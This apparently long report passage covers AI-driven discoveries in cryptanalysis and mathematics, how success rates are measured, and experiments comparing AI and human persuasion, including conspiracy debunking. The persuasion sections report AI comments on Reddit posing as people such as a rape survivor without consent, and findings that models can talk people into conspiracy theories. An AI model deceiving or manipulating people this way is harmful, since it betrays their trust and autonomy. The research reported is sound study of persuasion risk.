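The cryptographer Matthew Green stresses in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK invents no fundamentally new mathematics. In his view, the model applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The attack is still better classed as a strong discovery, by a narrow margin, even though reliance on known tools usually suggests a weak one. The right specialists had already examined HAWK as part of a process meant to break it, and two of them had published a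 paper on exactly this route, whereas the people with the right tools had never looked at the question in the eigenweights paper. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route, so the scheme may have had more than one weakness that its reviewers missed.

The other result concerns AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full method has. Mythos Preview improved on the best attack of its kind against seven rounds, which had held the record since 2013. Earlier attacks had to try 256 values at one stage and look each one up in a large table. The model devised a fingerprint that stays the same whichever value is correct, so one lookup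 replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other improvements the attack is, in theory, 200 to 800 times faster.

No one can run the attack, because the attacker would need the target to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages of the attacker's choice and would then need to perform about 2^89 operations. Green calls the result a small increment and doubts that the calculated speed-up would remain if everything the attack requires were counted. The result might still count as strong, because cryptographers had worked on this line of attack for years and the fingerprint is a new technique, but that depends on whether they confirm it and use it elsewhere.

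The AES search needed less mathematical guidance than the HAWK search but more persistence. The model's early messages described AES as too well studied to attack. The researcher's later instructions contained no cryptography and mainly told the model not to change targets or settle for easy findings. Three days later, the model reached the main idea. Checking it took much longer, as two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

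Anthropic has described further attacks in less detail. The largest reported gain is against a 13-round version of LEA, an encryption method for small devices that normally uses 24 rounds. The best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, far too many to collect. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. In July Anthropic was still working out how the attack behaves for different keys and had not published it in full. Because the attack is practical to run, other cryptographers will be able to test it on keys they choose, which they cannot do with the AES result.

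## Success rates when a system is given many problems

A success rate is the number of problems a system solved divided by the number it attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe solutions announced without the failures as "a numerator without a denominator". With both numbers, readers can estimate how many results another thousand problems would yield and what they would cost, if the new problems resemble the old ones.

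### What can distort a rate

The success rate depends most on the mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose a system solves 40% of easy open problems and 2% of hard ones. It will solve about 6% of a list with 10 easy and 90 hard problems, and about 36% of a list with 90 easy and 10 hard ones.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

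1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would solve about 5% of the problems with one attempt each and about 64% with 20 independent attempts each. The real gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

Developers can also spend more on each attempt, or build better software around the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a problem about matroids, which generalise the idea of independent directions in space. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress on it in its ordinary web interface. A system in which one agent writes proofs and another referees them failed in all three runs. A larger system, with seven agents adding to a shared store of checked facts, solved the problem in about five days. It proved 3,157 facts, of which the final proof needed 499. Liu helped build the larger system and heard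 of the problem because GPT-5.5 Pro had failed on it, so the larger system's advantage on a typical problem is probably smaller.

Finally, a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten Erdős problems that were not marked as solved but had published solutions, which they found with GPT-5's help. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on the Erdős website changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of those had been solved years earlier, so counting every change of status as a discovery gives too high a total.

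### Problems with a numerical score

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested the program-search system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most involve finding how large or small some quantity can be. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. The researchers reported every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly.

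The share of problems with an improvement would be hard to interpret, because the 67 include solved problems, where the best possible outcome is a draw. The improvements also vary in size. One concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional grid with p positions along each axis, where lines wrap around the edges, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

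points, for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 101, that is 266,501 of the grid's 1,030,301 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so only the small remainder is new.

Human advice could turn a failure into a success. The team asked for small Nikodym sets, a related kind of set, in a two-dimensional grid with q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, it soon came close to that number and eventually matched it. Ignoring constant factors, q^(3/2) is about 11 times q log q when q = 10,201. The researchers told AlphaEvolve only that a better answer existed, not how to find it, but nobody can supply even that information for a truly open problem.

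The team also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions. Its success therefore depended partly on these four mathematicians, and other users should expect weaker results. The team thinks the system is best at finding constructions that were within reach but nobody had spent the time to find. These count as weak discoveries under the working definition.

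### Running through a whole list

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind's proof-writing agent Aletheia worked through the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open, whether or not they suited it.

| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Aletheia returned a possible solution | 212 | 30% |
| Human graders reached a clear verdict | 200 | 29% |
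| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 137 were wrong. Eight of the 13 useful answers were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. The count of new solutions fell to five in February 2026, when the team reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery. The graders therefore had to assess about 40 answers for each new solution. The companion paper by Feng and colleagues credits Aletheia with resolving four open questions.

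*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs. The 13 include solutions found in the literature as well as new proofs, and the 700 rely on the website's labels, which nobody had checked one by one. Including solutions from the literature matters much more than the unchecked labels. Counting only new solutions lowers the rate from 1.9% to 0.7%, whereas if 50 of the 700 problems had already been solved, removing them would raise the lower rate only from 0.71% to 0.77%.

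Even with formal proofs, it can be unclear how many problems a system has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent tried to prove or disprove in Lean 353 statements about Erdős problems. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. Some of the statements were parts or variants of the same problem, so the nine covered only seven problems, of which four were unambiguously solved. One of the others, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open.

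### Answers that existed but were unpublished

The First Proof project avoids the uncertainty about the literature differently. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems that they had solved in their own research but not yet published. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, they gave AI systems about a week, less time than at least one of the problems had taken its human authors. They had also tested the problems on language models to check that the answers were not in the training data. Even so, someone soon found a partial proof of one problem in an archived copy of its author's website.

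Liu reports that experts judged about five of the ten solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. The difference means little, since a single disputed proof changes the rate by ten percentage points. The assessments also weren't fully independent. According to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), the Aletheia team entered the problems word for word, which rules out mathematical hints in the question, but evaluated the answers itself with help from other experts at Google.

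Solutions submitted by the public were worse. Daniel Litt looked over many of those in circulation and found them largely bogus. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that a model will produce a confident solution about 90% of the time, so getting an answer is almost no evidence that it is right.

For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees assessed 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and each submission went to two or three referees. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This result combines all four systems, so the best single system may have solved fewer. The referees also considered novelty, clarity and citations, so a pass was a stricter standard than correctness.

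These rates are far higher than Aletheia's on the Erdős list, largely because the problems were different. A specialist had already found a short proof for each First Proof problem, whereas an Erdős problem may be false, ambiguous or beyond any known method. Because those proofs already existed, the test measures skill more than discovery, and is better evidence of how often AI could supply a step in a mathematician's current work.

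### Hard problems chosen in advance

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a test that uses only open problems and gives every model the same budget. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his Erdős website. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He acknowledges that the choice is personal, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite subjects, sets in which all sums of pairs are different.

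Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human guidance or internet access, though it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checked that the proof was complete and addressed the exact statement.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. If the 68 were a random sample from a larger set of similar problems, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%.

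Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved five conjectures in all.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its score on the fixed budget was not luck. Success on problems 548 and 571 is less certain. If Astra's true chance of solving each one is one in three, a test with one attempt per problem will miss each of them two times out of three. Astra tried most of the other conjectures, 56 in all, between two and five times each, and solved none of them in 172 attempts.

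Astra's score depended on the spending limit. Astra solved Problem 1 during the main test, at a cost of $405. Epoch had been calculating Astra's spending with another model's lower prices, which allowed Astra to spend nearly twice the intended amount. When Epoch corrected the prices, it removed this solution from the score. A limit of $405 would have raised the score from two to three.

The problem is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. Erdős dated it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the largest number in the second set is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets where it was about 0.22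 × 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. This is a strong discovery because specialists had worked on the problem for decades.

At $300 per attempt, the main test cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Some of that money went on solving the same problems again, so the $44,000 figure overstates the cost of finding new solutions, but the extra spending clearly brought diminishing returns.

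The 3% figure may understate what Astra could do, for two reasons. First, a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on theorems that Lean's library lacks. Second, the list leaves out famous Erdős problems that AI had solved in the preceding months, including the unit-distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183. Astra would probably have scored higher on a list drawn up that spring. As AI systems solve the easier problems, harder ones are left, so a falling success rate on open problems would not necessarily mean that the systems had got worse.

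### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released the largest batch so far, 722 papers on 372 problems, produced by the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claims results on 9.3% of them. It claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solutions to special cases for another 27%, or about 100. A special case might be a proof for even numbers of a statement about all whole numbers.

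| What counts as a success | Results | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any claimed result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row uses Leech and colleagues' figure of 42% for results with a complete Lean proof, which may include some special cases. Another account puts the share at about a third, or 124 results. The difference is most likely due to timing. OpenAI said it would add formal proofs as it obtained them, so an early count would be lower. The two counts may also differ in whether they include partly formalised results. Liu describes about half of the release as unverified when it came out, which fits 42% better than a third. As of 10 October, nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

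Corrections have changed the totals very little so far. Within days OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Even if each withdrawn paper had counted as a full solution to a different problem, the rate would fall only from 5.9% to 5.8%.

Later checks suggest that many more of the papers contain mistakes. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checking system he works on, examined 11 of the preprints and found a significant mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, and the main conclusions survived revision. The 11 all claim progress on central problems, so they may not be typical, and some may be among the 14 that OpenAI had already revised. If the rest are similar, most of the written proofs probably contain errors, but most of the theorems are still true.

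A serious error could still affect several results at once, because some of the papers depend on others. One example is a claimed answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The question is whether a single procedure can tell if any given polynomial equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for whole-number solutions. The new proof relies on two other results from the same release, so it fails if either is wrong. Nobody had confirmed either result as of 10 October.

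Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. That is nearly five times the October rate for all claimed results and more than seven times the rate for full solutions. At 45%, the model would have produced about 1,800 results from 4,000 problems. An easier set of problems, more computing time per problem or a looser standard of success could each account for much of the difference, so it doesn't show that the model got worse or that the earlier claim was false. The October figure is the better guide to how the model would do on a broad range of open problems, because it comes from a much larger and more varied set.

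The model did not seem to do worse on important problems. The 372 problems with claimed results include 90 from a list of the 500 that AI models ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI posed all 500, the rate of claimed results on them was 18%, about twice the overall rate. That would be surprising if the most important problems were also the hardest. Perhaps OpenAI put more effort into these problems, or the AI ranking may favour the kinds of problems that AI models can solve.

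The cost is easier to compare with Epoch's. OpenAI says that the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. Their estimate excludes failures, and the model failed on about ten problems for each one on which it claimed a result. If failures cost as much as successes, each claimed full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000, a range that includes Epoch's figure of $10,000.

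Epoch's 3% and OpenAI's 5.9% are also compatible, given how few problems Epoch used. But Epoch published its procedure and used it for every model, while OpenAI ran its own test and did not use its standard procedure for the zeta-function result. OpenAI also released the prompts and a summary of the model's work for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had with the others.

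### Planted flaws in software

When a system is given a list of open problems in mathematics, the number of problems it attempted is known, but nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. For its AI Cyber Challenge, the US defence research agency DARPA therefore planted flaws in real open-source programs and counted how many the competitors' systems found.

Seven teams reached the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Their systems searched about 54 million lines of code without human help and had to find and patch flaws planted in it. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the planted flaws, around four-fifths of the total, and patched 43. The average cost was about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%, though the programs and flaws were different.

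The 54 flaws are the combined total for all seven teams, so they overstate what any one system could do. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because someone designed each to be detectable within the time allowed. A flaw that has survived in OpenSSL for 20 years has already escaped many searches. Like the First Proof problems, the planted flaws test a skill, because the organisers already knew the answers.

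The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11. Unlike the planted flaws, these were discoveries, but they have no success rate because nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained.

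## Experiments comparing AI and human persuaders

Like DARPA's planted flaws, experiments on persuasion test a skill. They compare how far an AI system and a human persuader change people's opinions.

### The standard design

Researchers ask each participant to rate a statement, such as "The voting age should be 16", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). They then randomly assign participants to talk with an AI system, talk with a person, or do something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Researchers use the group that did something unrelated as a control, to measure how much ratings change without persuasion.

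Suppose all three groups start with an average rating of 50. The control group ends at 51, the group that talked with people at 56, and the group that talked with the AI system at 60. The control group rose 1 point without persuasion, so the human persuaders had an effect of 5 points and the AI system had an effect of 9 points, a difference of 4.

A lead of 4 points could mean that everyone moved 4 points further, or that one person in ten moved 40 points further and nobody else did. It doesn't mean that 4% of people changed sides, because someone who goes from 20 to 24 still disagrees. Some researchers instead measure the share of people who support a proposal. An effect of 4 percentage points on that measure would turn a 50–50 split into 54–46.

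Asking for opinions beforehand also reduces the number of participants needed. The standard deviation might be 25 points for ratings and 15 for changes in ratings. By the 16/d² rule of thumb, detecting a 4-point difference would then take about 625 people per group using ratings alone, or 225 using changes in ratings.

### Debates and quizzes

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal data about the participant. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81.7% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a person without such data.

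With personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of success by 81.7% compared with human opponents, which is a smaller change than it sounds. If human opponents succeed in 50 debates out of 100, their odds are 1 to 1, and raising those odds to 1.817 to 1 means succeeding in 64 or 65. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which could easily be chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the data.

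The people in these debates earned nothing extra for being persuasive, so they may not have tried very hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested human persuaders who were paid for success. The researchers recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

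When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right.

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude's lead began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question during the quiz, mainly because quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. A single short conversation may therefore overstate how persuasive an AI system would be to someone who deals with it repeatedly and can check its claims.

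In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat the human persuaders overall, though it was better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because Liu and colleagues reused the human results from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning new quiz takers to a person or DeepSeek.

### Conversations about elections

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the US experiment in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

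The average combines a slight shift among people who already supported the candidate with a larger one among opponents. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. Effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters probably had less settled opinions about the measure than about Trump.

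These experiments had no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether a campaign volunteer would have done as well in the same conversation. Vargiu and Nai compare the results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But a point on a 0–100 scale is not the same as a percentage point of the vote, and people can ignore an advertisement more easily than a conversation they have agreed to have. According to a press release from Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

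### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far. The team, which includes researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals and then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human or AI. The control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

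The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000. A third experiment used canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

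| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The returning debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The largest was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI systems.

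Part of the AI's lead came from writing longer replies faster. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The lead may therefore not carry over to spoken arguments, where replies can't be delivered that quickly. Participants talked with strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor. The researchers also did not test experienced salespeople or politicians.

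The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and the AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by an average of 21.3p per participant and the canvassers raised them by 6.6p. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The canvassers also had to persuade people by typing, which is not how they had gained their experience.

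In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the political proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

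The political result is well supported for text chats between paid strangers, because the AI beat every human group and led on all ten proposals. It is less certain how much of this lead would remain if other teams used different topics, models and persuaders.

### Why earlier studies averaged out to no difference

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant average difference between AI and human persuaders. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies and put the difference at 0.01 standard deviations. This is a quarter of a point if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI led randomly chosen workers by 8.2 points.

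Hölbling and colleagues found that results varied a great deal between studies, and that differences in context explained much of the variation. An average near zero can include studies in which AI was more persuasive and studies in which people were. For example, if AI leads by 4 points in one study and trails by 4 in another of the same size, the average is zero.

The older studies also tested weaker models, often in a less favourable format. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes three experiments from late 2022 in which 4,829 Americans read one short message written by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or an ordinary person. A model that writes only one message can't answer objections or benefit from its speed. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, an even older meta-analysis of 121 experiments, also found AI and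 people equally persuasive overall. It included virtual assistants and robot journalists, so it is weak evidence about current models.

The quality of the human persuaders cannot explain why the newest study found an AI lead, because stronger opponents should have made that lead smaller. But newer models and live conversation do not guarantee a lead either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Among 5,198 participants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points. A second experiment, with 5,267 participants, compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The chatbot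 was no more persuasive than the advertisements.

Chen and colleagues chose the teacher's video because it did very well in earlier research, so matching it is harder than matching a typical person. They also instructed their chatbot to listen and build rapport, while Hackenburg and colleagues instructed theirs to supply information. The two results are compatible if a current model beats people in typed conversation when it has good instructions, but has no clear advantage over a well-made video.

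### From paid participants to the public

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, but a campaign must first persuade people to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot on Meta's social networks, and some of the ads offered people $1 to chat with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

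They then estimated the cost of winning one supporter who stays persuaded for about a month. In the first experiment, about 5 percentage points of the effect remained after five weeks, or one extra supporter for every 20 people. Each conversation with someone recruited through advertisements that offered no payment cost $3.68, so 20 conversations cost $74. Paying participants lowered the estimate to $53, or to $48 for people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

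Chen and colleagues assumed that real viewers of the video would respond only 1% as strongly as participants in the experiment, which means one supporter per 2,000 viewers. At 5 cents per view, that comes to $100 per supporter. The chatbot looks cheaper only because they reduced the video's effect by 99% and left the chatbot's effect unchanged.

The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign professionals. Their median estimate was 14%, which would put the video's cost at about $7 per supporter. Real users might also respond less to the chatbot than paid participants did, which would raise the chatbot's cost above $74. These figures do not show that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes. Video advertisements can also reach far more people.

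Changes in opinion are also an unreliable guide to changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment, and there was no clear correlation in the second. A persuader who changes opinions more than another may therefore not be better at getting people to act. The donation experiment tested this directly, but only for sums up to £1.

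In the best-known test outside a paid study, researchers at the University of Zurich spent months posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Participants didn't know about the test until the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The moderators and many academics condemned the test because nobody had consented to it and because some of the AI accounts had posed as people such as a rape survivor.

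The researchers decided not to publish, so the claim never went through peer review. They also did not randomly assign forum users to receive AI or human replies. They compared the AI comments with ordinary forum comments, many of which take little effort and may answer different kinds of posts. The AI comments may have been more persuasive, but the draft's figures cannot show by how much.

There seems to be no published field trial from 2026 in which a campaign randomly assigned ordinary voters to hear from a persuasive chatbot or a human canvasser. *BallotBot*, a study of California's November 2024 referendums by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, comes closer to real conditions than most. The researchers randomly gave voters either a chatbot that answered questions using the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped voters answer detailed questions about the measures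 but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted. It was built to inform, so a chatbot designed to win votes might have had more effect.

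## What experiments with AI have shown about how persuasion works

Researchers have also used AI to study why people change their minds, which a contest between a chatbot and a canvasser doesn't show. In some experiments, the AI system is the persuader being studied, and researchers change its training or instructions to see what makes it more or less persuasive. In others, researchers use AI to run experiments that would otherwise be impractical, such as arguing with thousands of people about the particular beliefs each of them holds. An AI system could also propose an explanation of persuasion for researchers to test on people, but almost all the published results come from the first two uses.

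### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists often treated belief in conspiracy theories as a standard example of resistance to evidence. A popular account held that such beliefs meet psychological needs, such as the need for control, for certainty or to feel unique. If people believe a theory because they want to, facts should do little to change their minds. There was also little evidence that any method of debunking worked on people who already believed a conspiracy theory.

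Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Suppose two people believe that the moon landings were faked, one because of the shadows in the photographs and the other because of the radiation in space. A leaflet about shadows gives the second person no reason to reconsider. Answering everyone's own evidence takes somebody who knows a great deal about many theories, so Costello and colleagues gave the job to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Their experiment had four steps:

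1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it.
2. The model summarised the theory in a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either the theory or a neutral topic with the model. In discussions of the theory, the model had instructions to argue against it.
4. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the statement again.

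Participants knew they were talking to an AI system. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. The average reduction was about 20% of the original belief. After the conversation, 27.4% of the treatment group in the first experiment rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three-quarters still didn't lean against it.

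The effect had not detectably shrunk after two months. This is unusual, since much of the effect in the election experiments disappeared within a month. Perhaps people forget an argument about a candidate more easily than a specific answer to a question that had been bothering them, but the experiments did not test this.

The original analysis contained errors. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had inconsistently applied its rules for screening participants, and that a coding mistake had added rows that did not belong to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20%, though the more detailed figures above come from the original analysis. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots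 help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, which is better support than a corrected analysis of the same data.

Later experiments tested why the conversations work. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in a test with 955 people, the conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people, and most of the changes did not eliminate the effect. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. People can misjudge what changed their minds, so this is weaker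 evidence than the experimental comparisons.

The team has also tried harder subjects. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to beliefs closely tied to religious and ethnic identity. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, other experiments took place soon after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot could still counter conspiracy theories about these events, although little debunking material existed yet for the model to draw on. It was instructed to admit when there was too little information to draw a conclusion.

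A fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims in the original conversations as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. People seem to respond to detailed arguments that address their own reasons, whether or not the conclusion is true.

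The 2024 result is a strong discovery by the working definition. Specialists had tried to change these beliefs with little success, and others have since built on the method. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025), an independent reanalysis, calls it a very important methodological advance for a field that had mostly relied on fixed texts. The human researchers made the discovery, because they proposed the explanation and designed the test, although the model wrote all the arguments.

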